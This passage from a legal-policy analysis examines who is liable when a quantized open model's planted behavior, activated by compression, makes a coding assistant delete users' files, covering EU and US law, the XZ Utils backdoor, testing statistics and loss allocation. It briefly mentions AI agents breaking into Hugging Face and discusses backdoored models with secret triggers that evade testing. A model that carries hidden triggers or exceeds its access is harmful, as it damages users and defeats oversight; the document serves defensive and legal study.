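Willison recalls that the original description of llama.cpp, from March 2023, included the words "hacked in an evening". The program's core developers now work for Hugging Face and still maintain it full-time, according to Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026). Outside volunteers also contribute.

The engine vLLM began in a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. In January 2026, some of its creators and core maintainers announced a company, Inferact, whose stated mission is to grow vLLM (Mo, Kwon and colleagues, *Inferact Launched*, 2026). Investors provided $150 million and valued the company at $800 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026). The PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts the open-source project.

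Ollama is also a company, and it raised $65 million in July 2026, bringing its total to $88 million (The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*). It has 14 staff for nearly nine million users, according to BetaKit's *Kitematic founders nab $65 million USD to help devs run AI models*. Ollama also distributes compressed models through its official library, so it is a host for those files, and a re-uploader for any copies it made itself.

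Funding makes the open-source exemption harder for these companies to claim, and a court can expect more care from a funded company than from a hobbyist. But funding alone doesn't make any of them liable.

### Manufacturers, stewards and volunteers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) assigns duties according to who controls a piece of software and whether anyone makes money from it.

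| Person or organization | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor who doesn't control releases | None | None |
| Individual who maintains a free tool without monetizing it | None | None |
| Foundation or company that gives a free tool lasting support | Open-source software steward | Security policy, cooperation with authorities, limited reporting |
| Company that sells a product built on the engine | Manufacturer | Risk assessment, secure design, component checks, updates, reporting |

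A steward must be a legal person, such as a foundation or company, so an individual can't be one. Authorities can't fine stewards. Fines for manufacturers can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm CMS.

Under the European Commission's guidance of July 2026, a company that offers both free and paid versions of a program is only a steward for the free version, even if the two are almost identical (Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)). But a free program counts as placed on the market if its maker uses it to monetize another product or service. Ollama's free program can also run larger models in Ollama's cloud (SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform* (2026)). If that cloud earns money, Ollama is probably a manufacturer.

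Hugging Face's position with llama.cpp is less certain. It gives the engine away but also uses it in a paid service. OSADL, an association for open-source software in industry, says the Act covers commercial distribution but not commercially driven development, which would make Hugging Face a steward. The French consultancy inno³ lists integration into a commercial service among the Act's gray areas. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that an industry coalition still considers steward status unresolved after the final guidance.

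vLLM's steward is probably a Linux Foundation entity. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* says the foundation's legal entities are the stewards of the projects they host, and that they file the official reports. Inferact would be the manufacturer of any product it builds on vLLM and sells for use on customers' own machines.

### Whether model weights fall within the Act

The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code". The chip maker Microchip's *Securing the Intangibles* takes this to mean either instructions that a processor executes directly or source code that a programmer writes. Weights are neither, because the processor multiplies by them rather than executing them. On that reading, the Act doesn't cover a bare file of weights, even if someone sells it.

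The Product Liability Directive doesn't define software, so it can be read to include model weights. The wording of the Cyber Resilience Act favors a narrower reading that excludes them. The same file could therefore be a product in a claim for compensation but not under cybersecurity law. This would be awkward, since weights can make an agent leak data as effectively as program code can.

The question matters less once a company builds the model into a program. CMS considers a business to be a manufacturer if it does this and markets the result under its own name. However, according to Orrick, cloud services that users only reach remotely are regularly outside the Act. If the assistant in the example runs entirely on the company's servers, the Act probably doesn't apply to it, although the Product Liability Directive does.

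The Commission has left open how the Cyber Resilience Act applies to model weights. Its guidance is non-binding and contains 67 practical examples, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Orrick's summary of the guidance mentions no rule for weights and says that the overlap with the AI Act is left to possible later guidance. The January 2026 version of the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) covers how the Act relates to nine other EU laws, but not the AI Act.

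If weights did count as products, each compressed copy might be a separate one, because the guidance treats variants with different configurations as distinct. Under the same guidance, later downloads of an unchanged version don't place it on the market again. A court could apply the same rule under the Product Liability Directive, whose articles don't settle the question.

### Checking components

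From December 2027, manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they integrate other people's components, including free ones. Recital 34 of the Act suggests four checks:

- whether the component carries the CE marking, a manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU requirements
- whether it receives regular security updates
- whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it
- whether it passes additional security tests

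A model with planted behavior could pass the first three checks. Free components often have no CE marking, a dishonest publisher can issue regular updates, and no database lists a behavior that nobody has found. Only the fourth check can reveal the behavior, and only if the company tests the compressed copy. The Act requires more diligence for riskier components, so a company whose model writes scripts for customers should test the compressed copy.

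The Act defines a component as software or hardware, so the due-diligence rule may not literally cover model weights. A company can't rely much on this gap, because it must also assess the risks of its whole product. The rule clearly covers inference engines, so a company that builds its product on llama.cpp has to check that software.

A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and share any fix it has developed. This works badly if the vulnerability is planted behavior, because the report would go to the person who planted it. The manufacturer should secure its evidence before sending the report, and alert the host and the authorities at the same time as it sends it.

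Manufacturers must also keep testing throughout the support period, which is normally at least five years. Orrick notes that they must review whether new threats require different tests, rather than just repeat the same ones. A commercial engine maker would therefore have to follow the research on compression.

### Reporting within 24 hours

The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines have applied since September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer reports through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also inform affected users.

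The deadline runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. The Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). One customer's empty folder would hardly be enough, but 150 insecure answers out of 200 might be. The platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so the manufacturer should note the time itself.

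The duty covers vulnerabilities that a malicious actor has exploited in a system without its owner's permission. If the assistant is within the Act, the deleted photographs fit this description fairly well. The engine is harder to call vulnerable. Its rounding can be exploited, but so can that of every similar tool, and the authorities would learn nothing new from a report of this. An engine maker that learns of a particular manipulated model can still report it voluntarily, and under Article 17 reporting alone doesn't increase its liability.

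Stewards have to report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that they are involved in development, and severe incidents only if these affect the systems they provide for that development. LF Energy gives the example of an attack on a project's release process and tells its projects that the duty began in September 2026. But the article that extends reporting to stewards is not one of the provisions that apply early, so on a strict reading the duty does not begin until December 2027.

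### The XZ Utils backdoor

The closest precedent in ordinary software is the attack on XZ Utils, a free set of programs, included in most Linux systems, that shrink files without losing information. Lasse Collin had maintained them for years as an unpaid hobby. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to accept more help. Jia Tan eventually gained the power to publish releases.

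In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of XZ Utils with a backdoor, a hidden way into the computer. Two compressed files, presented as test files, contained the harmful code but did nothing on their own. An altered build script extracted the code when someone built XZ Utils as a package for certain common Linux systems. The code then interfered with the program that handles remote logins, letting the holder of a secret key run commands on the machine.

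The people who built the packages activated the backdoor by following their normal procedure, as does the engineer who activates a model's hidden behavior by compressing it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because remote logins on his test system took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, when it had spread mainly to test versions of Linux.

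Public blame fell mostly on Jia Tan, whose real identity remains unknown. Many commentators also criticized companies that depend on volunteers without supporting them. Few blamed Collin, and hardly anyone blamed the makers of the standard build tools that unpacked and compiled the harmful code. Those toolmakers are in the same position as engine maintainers, so the episode gives limited support to the view that the makers of a correctly working tool are not to blame. The support is limited because no major loss became known and apparently no court ruled on liability.

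Linux distributors withdrew the two versions within days, and Collin released a clean one in May. In April 2024, two open-source foundations warned other projects about similar attempts to win maintainers' trust. The attack strengthened the case for building packages directly from a project's public code, because the altered build script was only in the release archive. Anyone who compared that archive with the public code could have found it.

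No such comparison exposes planted behavior in a model, because the published weights are the same everywhere. Jia Tan also had to deceive the people running a trusted project and needed more than two years to gain control of it, while a dishonest publisher needs only an account on a host. And the harmful code was inside XZ Utils, whereas the engine in the example contains nothing harmful. XZ Utils would be a much closer precedent if an insider altered llama.cpp to sabotage the models it compresses, because the tool itself would then be defective.

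### Federal software rules in the United States

American federal rules put little direct pressure on toolmakers. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to get signed statements from software producers that they had followed secure development practices. Agencies didn't need a statement for open-source software they downloaded for free. In January 2025 President Biden ordered producers to support their statements with evidence, but President Trump withdrew the evidence requirement that June.

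In January 2026 the Office also withdrew the general requirement for a statement. Each agency now decides what to ask for based on its own assessment of the risk, and may still use the old form or request a list of components. Congress has told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, which must cover supply-chain risks such as data poisoning.

None of these rules gives the two victims in the example a claim, but voluntary government guidelines could help them in a negligence case. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a framework for secure software development, with a 2024 supplement for generative AI, that a court could treat as evidence of good practice.

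### Warnings and a comparison test

Compression software could easily display a warning when it finishes, such as "This copy may behave differently from the model you tested. Test it before use." The warning would reach engineers who never read research papers. It would also protect the maker, because a deployer who ignored it could no longer claim that nobody had told them. But people stop reading a message they see every time, so a commercial tool could require users to confirm the warning once for each new model.

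A test would help more. llama.cpp already includes a program that compares how the published and compressed versions predict the next word. For each position in a text it calculates

difference = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the probability that the published model gives a word, *q* is the compressed model's probability for the same word, and the sum covers all possible words. Suppose that only two continuations are possible, one safe and one flawed, and that the published model gives them 90% and 10%. If ordinary rounding changes this to 88% and 12%, the difference is about 0.002. If planted behavior changes it to 20% and 80%, the difference is about 1.15.

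An average can hide a large change that occurs at only a few positions. If the large change occurs at one position in a thousand and the small one everywhere else, the average rises only from 0.002 to about 0.003. The program should therefore show the largest differences as well as the average, and let users supply text from their own field. Ordinary compression also produces some large differences, so users need results from a clean model for comparison. The test would still miss behavior that depends on a secret trigger.

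People who compress a model because it doesn't fit on their computer may be unable to run the published version, so the test should be optional for home users. Re-uploaders and companies should run it routinely. The test would also catch accidental damage, such as the damage Patodiya found in seven compressed models in Ollama's library, which could barely write code. This gives toolmakers a reason to offer the test even if they think an attack is unlikely.

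### Safer defaults and a channel for reports

A safer default compression method would become the new target, because publishers who hide behavior in models they post to a public host target the common defaults. Adding random noise before rounding would make targeting harder, but the right amount is difficult to choose, and an investigator could not repeat the compression exactly unless the tool stored the random seed.

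Better record-keeping is a more realistic default. Popular GGUF files lack a complete record of their source and settings, which the tool could write into each compressed copy automatically. The record wouldn't prevent an attack, but it would help investigators afterwards and require no effort from the user.

Toolmakers also need a public address for security reports. They can't repair a manipulated model, but software that downloads models can check each model's fingerprint against a list of known bad ones and refuse to load any that match. Ollama could do this for millions of users. A commercial maker that receives solid proof of a problem and does nothing for months would be in a weak legal position, since recital 31 of the Cyber Resilience Act says that a lack of security updates can trigger a manufacturer's liability.

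### The burden on unpaid maintainers

Volunteers can't be expected to do all this. The newsletter CyberMaterial reports that 61% of non-commercial developers are unsure of their status under the Cyber Resilience Act. It also reports that published vulnerabilities across more than 12,000 open-source projects rose by 394% in a year, as AI made them easier to find. Every extra report takes time that a volunteer could have spent fixing errors.

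Making unpaid maintainers legally responsible for every model that users compress could also lead more of them to hand their projects to people they barely know. The XZ Utils attacker succeeded partly because Collin, the maintainer, was overworked and had reason to welcome help from a stranger.

A volunteer should only have to describe the tool honestly, correct errors in its code and pass on credible reports. A foundation can run the reporting channel and coordinate the comparison test. The companies that earn money from the engines should pay to build and maintain that test, because they have the staff to do it and their customers rely on the result.

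## What the deployer owes

The deployer has the last chance to catch planted behavior before it harms anyone, and victims can often find the deployer before anyone else involved. How much care the law expects depends mainly on who besides the deployer might be harmed.

| Deployer | Who is at risk | Likely basis of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who runs the model at home | Mostly the hobbyist | Negligence, if someone else suffers harm |
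| Freight company that uses it in its own offices | Employees and business partners | Negligence and contract; strict liability for tools it builds itself |
| Software company that sells the assistant | Customers, and people who depend on their code | Strict liability, contract and negligence |

### Testing the copy that runs

The engineer in the example tested the model before compressing it. The main duty researchers propose for deployers is to test the compressed copy as well. Dardini and colleagues put this first in a list of countermeasures ordered from least to most demanding, since it needs no further training of the model.

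They also suggest giving the same prompts to the published and compressed versions and comparing the answers, especially on subjects where a mistake would be dangerous. A comparison can reveal changes that a reader might miss in a single answer. In one of their experiments, compression shifted models' summaries of political texts to the right by up to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, as measured by an automatic classifier.

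They also suggest compressing the model by several methods and checking whether the copies behave differently. They consider this only a partial defense, because some planted behavior still appears when the method changes. If every copy misbehaves in the same way, comparing them won't reveal it.

For a coding assistant, the company can automate much of the testing. It can run each script the model writes in an isolated environment on a folder of dummy photographs, then count the files before and after. If the model often writes scripts that delete files, the company will find out without having to read the code.

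### What 300 clean answers prove

Suppose the company runs 300 independent prompts and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. A model with a higher rate would fail at least once in 95% or more of sets of tests this size. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of clean tests.

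For a product with many users, 1% is a lot. If customers request 2,000 scripts a day, a model at that limit would write 20 harmful ones. The test will usually miss rarer behavior.

| How often the behavior appears | Chance that 300 tests reveal it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 prompts | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |

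These figures assume that the test prompts resemble real use. If only 15 of the 300 prompts ask the model to handle files, a clean result puts an upper limit of about 18% on the failure rate for file tasks, which is too high to reassure the customer with the photographs. The figures also assume that the tester detects every failure. If a scanner detects only half of them, the limit doubles to about 2%. And if the behavior needs a secret trigger, even 30,000 ordinary prompts may not reveal it.

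The main burden is the time it takes to judge the answers. A person who spends two minutes on each answer needs 10 hours for 300 answers and about 100 hours for 2,995. An automatic check like the one with the dummy photographs makes the larger test practical, so a company that can automate its test has little excuse for stopping at 300.

### Other precautions and their costs

| Precaution | Benefit | Cost or limit |
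|---|---|---|
| Choosing an established publisher | It has a reputation to lose, and victims can find it | Fewer models to choose from; new publishers lose out |
| Using an official compressed copy | The publisher's tests apply to the file that runs | Few formats; no protection from a dishonest publisher |
| Reviewing code before it runs | Catches some flaws that testing missed | Staff time for every script |
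| Restricting permissions | Limits the damage even if nobody detects the behavior | Less convenient; rules out some tasks |
| Keeping logs | Helps to find the cause and warn the right customers | Storage, and duties under privacy law |

Human code review suits the freight company, which may use two scripts a week. At 2,000 scripts a day and two minutes per script, the software company would need 67 hours of review every day. It could instead use an automatic scanner or have a model from a different publisher check each script, which would take more computation.

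Restricted permissions are the best protection against behavior with a secret trigger because they work even if nobody has found the trigger. The company could supply a small program that runs the scripts and keeps deleted files in a recovery folder for 30 days. The company shouldn't rely on telling the model never to delete anything, since a manipulated model may ignore the instruction.

### When skipping a precaution is negligent

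American lawyers often approach this question with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew accidentally set loose a barge loaded with flour, which drifted away and sank. The barge owner's watchman had gone ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner shared the blame, and wrote that liability depends on whether

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. He held that the owner should have had a watchman on board during working hours, so it had to bear part of the loss. The barge owner hadn't set the barge adrift, just as the software company didn't plant the behavior. It was still at fault for leaving out a reasonable precaution.

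For testing, *P* should be the probability of a harm that the test would have prevented. The test is worth its cost when *P* is greater than *B* divided by *L*. The amounts in this table are invented.

| Deployer | Cost of the test | Possible loss | Worthwhile if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | €50 | €200 | 1 in 4 |
| Freight company | €1,000 | €50,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Software company | €2,000 | €1 million | 1 in 500 |
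| Bank | €20,000 | €100 million | 1 in 5,000 |

Nobody knows how often publishers plant harmful behavior, but there is better evidence on accidental damage. Patodiya found that 7 of the 291 compressed models in Ollama's library, or about 1 in 42, failed almost completely at writing code. That rate is above the threshold for every business in the table. But a user quickly notices when a model can't write code, so the loss would be much smaller than the table assumes. Patodiya's figure is therefore a better reason to check every compressed copy briefly than to search at length for sabotage.

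Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, and family photographs are hard to price. European courts generally don't use the formula, but they weigh similar factors. German courts, for example, ask what a careful member of the trade would do to protect others and whether the effort is reasonable.

### Industry custom

The software company may be able to show that hardly anyone in its trade tests compressed copies. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Judge Hand's decisions, explains why this might not be enough. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed the weather reports that could have warned them in time.

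Only one company on that coast had equipped its tugs with radios. The radios on the tugs in the case belonged to the crew, and Hand described them as partly a toy. He still held the tugs' owner responsible, because a reliable radio cost little and offered great protection. He reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

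Testing the compressed copy is also cheap and available. But an engineer may never have heard that compression can activate hidden behavior, whereas a tug captain knew that storms happen. Custom is also still relevant evidence, though not conclusive. The company's defense would be much weaker if its compression tool had displayed a warning or its competitors had begun to test.

A claimant must also show that the precaution would have prevented the harm, and a test would probably have missed behavior with a secret trigger. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims when reasonable care can't eliminate the risk of AI agents harming others. Negligence is often inadequate for planted behavior with a trigger, and the victim then needs a strict liability claim.

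### What courts can expect of a bank and a hobbyist

A bank already has security staff and test systems, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to test their information systems. If a bank compresses a model to help process payments, a court could expect it to run thousands of test prompts, compare the compressed model with the published one, and require a second approval before any money moves. Few courts would excuse the bank because it hadn't heard of the research showing that compression can activate hidden behavior.

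A hobbyist should follow the tool's instructions, keep a backup and try a script on copies of the files before running it on a neighbor's computer. Expecting a statistical test would be excessive. More care is reasonable if the hobbyist turns the model into a free app with thousands of users, because the possible loss is greater and a test takes no more work.

A small software company falls between the two, but being small or inexperienced is not a defense in itself. Courts generally hold people who offer a professional service to the standard of that profession. A two-person company can choose a product it can test, or limit what the product can do.

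### Strict liability for a free component

All this matters most to the business client, which has to rely on contract or fault. How carefully the company tested makes no difference to the private customer's claim under the Product Liability Directive, because the company is the assistant's manufacturer and Article 8(1) makes it liable for a defect in the built-in model too.

Using a free model would not excuse the company from liability. Under recital 15, if a hobbyist published the model outside any commercial activity, the company may be the only party the customer can sue under the Directive. A paid model from a solvent publisher can be cheaper once the company accounts for that risk.

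The company can't excuse itself by saying it didn't expect the model's behavior. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes.

The company's responsibility continues after the launch. If a stranger replaces the model on the company's servers, and the company learns of this but leaves the file in place, it could no longer argue that the defect arose after the launch. Article 11(2) removes that defense when the manufacturer fails to supply an update needed for safety. Withdrawing the model quickly is less risky than the company may fear. A court takes a recall into account, but under recital 34 a recall does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

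The freight company is not liable as a manufacturer if it only uses an assistant that someone else made. But under Article 4(10), it is a manufacturer if it builds a product for its own use, such as a route planner that uses the compressed model. This is true even if compressing the model would not by itself make the company a manufacturer.

### The injured person's own fault

Under Article 13(2), a court may reduce or refuse the customer's compensation if her own fault contributed to the damage. The software company will point out that she ran a script without reading it and had no backup.

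The complaint that she should have read the script is weak. She uses the assistant because she can't program, and the company knows that many of its customers can't. Recital 31 also treats some careless use as foreseeable, such as a machine operator losing concentration.

A German ruling supports her on this point. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a court held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries in its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. The case was about false statements, not defective products, but the software company would be making much the same argument as Google.

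The missing backup is a better point, because keeping twenty years of pictures in one place is risky with or without AI. The court is most likely to reduce her compensation if the assistant showed a message asking her to make a backup first and she clicked past it. If her material loss was €1,200 and the court found her 25% at fault, she would receive €900. The company therefore benefits from showing the message, even though a warning can't make a defective product safe. Another example, from recital 55, is a person who carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

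The business client's claim is under national law, which usually has a similar rule, but courts expect more of a business than of a private person. The client put code from an AI assistant straight into a live ordering system. If an hour of testing would have revealed the error, the client may have to bear a considerable part of its own loss.

### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act adds few duties in the case of the coding assistant. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. As the provider of an AI system, the software company must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't have to carry out the Act's conformity assessment.

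Once the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, the provider of the system that ranks job applicants must ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 specifically mentions attacks through manipulated pre-trained components, which it calls model poisoning. A provider that tested only the uncompressed model would find it hard to show that it had dealt with this risk.

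The freight company that buys the system is a deployer in the Act's sense. Under Article 26 it must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- put competent people in charge of oversight
- monitor the system, and stop using it and report the problem if it appears dangerous
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months

If the instructions name a tested compression format, a deployer who uses a different one would probably breach the duty to follow the instructions. A hobbyist at home has none of a deployer's duties.

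Instructions can cover only what their author knows. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why a business that uses AI may not know about a risk: a supplier keeps the information confidential, the supplier doesn't know about the risk either, or the risk arises only when several suppliers' technologies interact. Planted behavior that compression activates is an example of the third, and the publisher is also hiding it on purpose. A deployer that only collects its suppliers' documents has therefore done little to protect anyone from this kind of harm.

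### California's AB 316

If the customer lived in California, the software company could not defend itself by arguing that the AI deleted her photographs on its own. A law known as AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, has barred that defense since 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. The company used the model, so the law applies whether or not compression counts as modification.

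The law is partly a precaution. In June 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* reported no known case of a defendant succeeding with this defense, though it mentioned a Canadian attempt. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a traveler that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

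Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would prevent defendants from presenting evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final text expressly allows all three. The customer still has to prove her case, and the software company can still argue that the publisher sabotaged the model and that no reasonable test would have found the behavior.

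AB 316 therefore matters less once someone has traced the harm to the publisher, because the company can then blame the publisher. Until then, saying only that its model did something inexplicable is not a defense, so the company has good reason to keep logs and investigate.

Section 1714.46 appears unchanged since it took effect. The closest new California laws are SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An early version of SB 813 would have given certified AI a rebuttable presumption against liability, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in 2025. WilmerHale reports that public authorities enforce both laws, so neither gives the customer a claim of her own.

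Two proposals in Congress, neither of them law, could change the rules further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September 2026 would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. Those might include AB 316, depending on the final wording. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to make the makers and users of advanced AI liable for its misuse.

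### Whether an innocent company should pay

The software company may have to pay for the photographs even though it did not plant the hidden behavior, which many people will find unfair. Reed and colleagues, who write about regulation rather than compensation, argue that putting the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things it did not know about or control. They would consider what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, but would still hold the business that uses the AI primarily responsible.

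The usual argument for holding the deploying company responsible is that it chose the configuration and profits from it. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported AB 316, similarly told the Senate committee that those who benefit from AI must also accept the risks.

The company's choice to compress the model is a convincing reason to hold it responsible when that choice saved it money at someone else's risk. The company compressed the model to save memory and skipped the test that should have followed. The reason is weaker if the company used the publisher's official compressed copy, or if the behavior had a trigger that no test would have found.

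The argument from profit still applies in those cases, because the company can spread the cost. If it expects to pay €40,000 a year in compensation and has 20,000 subscribers, it needs €2 a year from each of them. The customer can't spread her loss and couldn't have tested the model. Both parties are innocent, so it seems fairer for the company to pay her.

That reasoning doesn't extend to a hobbyist who earns nothing from the model. It is also less persuasive when the business client makes the claim, because the client profits from the assistant too and could have tested the code. Fault and contract are a better basis for that claim. The reasoning also doesn't help if one bad model bankrupts a small company before it has paid anyone. Such a company needs insurance, and an insurer may well ask whether it tested the copy it runs.

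## Dividing the loss

The customer can usually collect from the software company, because it sold her the assistant and she knows where to find it. The company may not have to bear the whole loss, since it can demand money from the publisher and perhaps from the host. If the publisher has disappeared, either the other parties or the victim must absorb its share. The law therefore has to settle both how much each party owes the victim and how the parties divide that sum among themselves.

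### Fault, control, cost and operation

Under a fault principle, each party pays according to how badly it behaved. The publisher would pay most because it hid the behavior on purpose. The company would pay something if a careful company would have tested the compressed copy, and the host would pay nothing unless it ignored a credible report. Colorado applies this principle to some discrimination claims over automated decisions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that courts divide fault between developers and deployers under the state's 2026 law.

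*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) also starts from what each party meant to do. It argues that when someone strips the safety features from a model, the developer's liability should fall and that person's should rise. This reasoning favors the engineer in the example, who changed the model's behavior without meaning to.

Buytaert, writing on dri.es in July 2026, would instead ask who controlled the choices that made the harm possible. Several parties can be responsible for one incident because each had a chance to prevent it. He notes that in many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for an accident the customer later causes. In the example, the publisher controlled the training, the company controlled the testing and what its scripts could delete, and the host controlled the information about the file on its page. Knowing who had control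 helps identify who should answer for the harm, but not how much each should pay. The engineer also controlled the compression without knowing its effect, and Buytaert accepts that control isn't the only thing that matters.

A third approach comes from the economics of accidents. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) propose that courts assign the loss to whoever was best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. This "cheapest cost avoider" bears the loss even without being careless. The party who will pay for the accidents thus decides whether a precaution is worth its cost, a decision the court makes under Judge Hand's formula.

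The publisher is plainly the cheapest cost avoider in the example, since it could prevent the harm by not sabotaging the model. But liability influences only people who expect to pay damages. If the publisher is anonymous, a court that wants to prevent harm has to look for the next cheapest cost avoider.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some commentators proposed a simpler rule that whoever deploys a model is responsible for what it does, as if they had done it themselves. A company couldn't escape liability by using someone else's open model. The victim would need to find only one party, and that party would have a strong reason to invest in prevention. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) treats strict liability for deployers of AI agents as an open legal question.

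The rule works less well if the assistant runs on the customer's own laptop, because she would then be running the model and would bear her own loss unless the law treated the company as the deployer. A company could also run its models through a subsidiary that owns nothing. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the main basis for liability, partly because it takes better account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. A small company may earn little from a nearly free tool that helps thousands of users, yet under strict liability it pays for all the harm.

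| Principle | Who pays if an ordinary test would have found the behavior | Who pays if the behavior needs a secret trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Mostly the publisher, partly the company | The publisher; the company only if it was careless about permissions |
| Control | The publisher, the company and perhaps the host | The publisher, and the company for what its scripts could delete |
| Lowest cost of prevention | The publisher, or else whoever can test most cheaply | The publisher, or else the company, which can restrict permissions |
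| Strict liability of whoever runs the model | The company | The company |

The principles differ most when the behavior has a trigger and nobody can find the publisher. If the company was careful, the fault principle leaves the whole loss with the customer, while strict liability puts it on the company.

### One test by the host or 5,000 by deployers

The cheapest cost avoider is hard to identify without figures, so here are some invented ones. The host can test a model for €500. The model has 5,000 deployers, and each would spend €200 on a test of its own:

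5,000 × €200 = €1,000,000

The host's test costs 1/2,000 of that. On these figures, the host should bear the loss, even though it neither planted nor activated the behavior.

But the host doesn't know beforehand which model to test. If it has to test 100,000 models, it pays

100,000 × €500 = €50,000,000

Deployers test only the models they use. If the popular model still has 5,000 deployers and each of the other 99,999 models has one, the deployers' tests cost about €21 million in total, less than half of what the host would pay. Testing by the host costs less only when models have more than €500 / €200 = 2.5 deployers on average. The cheapest arrangement would be for the host to test the popular model and for deployers to test the rest. This would cost about €20 million, nearly all of it for models with only one deployer each.

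If only one of the 100,000 models hides harmful behavior, and that behavior would cause a loss of €1 million, testing them all costs twenty times as much as it saves. Testing fewer would be sensible, but the law would still have to determine who bears the losses that nobody prevented.

The figures are also based on the false assumption that the two kinds of test are equivalent. A host might check for insecure code but never ask for a script that sorts photographs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law to warn that if several parties can each reduce a risk, a party with no liability will invest too little in doing so. Making the host pay for the whole loss would therefore encourage deployers to stop testing. The EU's ban on general monitoring duties for hosts is also an obstacle to making them pay for all of it.

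### Several liable parties under the Directive

The Product Liability Directive first makes sure that the injured person gets paid, and it doesn't adopt any one of these principles for dividing a loss. Under Article 12(1), businesses liable for the same damage under the Directive can be jointly and severally liable, which means the customer can recover her whole loss from any one of them. She can sue the company, a commercial publisher or both, but she can't collect the same loss twice.

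Under Article 13(1), the company cannot reduce the compensation it owes by the share of the loss that an outsider caused. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a third party who exploits a security hole in a product. The product's maker still owes full compensation if the hole made the product defective.

Under Article 14, a business that has paid compensation can seek reimbursement, or recourse, from the others liable under the Directive. National law determines how much it gets. Under German law, for instance, the amount traditionally depends on how far each party caused the damage. Two companies that owe their customers the same amount in different member states could therefore recover different amounts from the same publisher.

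These articles don't apply to a hobbyist publisher, a volunteer re-uploader or, in most cases, the host, because the Directive doesn't make them liable. To recover anything from them, the company needs a claim under national law, usually based on fault.

### A loss of one million euros

Suppose the coding assistant destroys many customers' private files, causing losses of €1,000,000. A court finds the publisher 80% responsible, the deployer (the software company) 15% and the host 5%. The host bears a share in this example because it ignored a precise report and national law makes it liable for doing so. Nobody can trace the publisher.

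| Rule | Deployer pays | Host pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | €150,000 | €50,000 | €200,000 |
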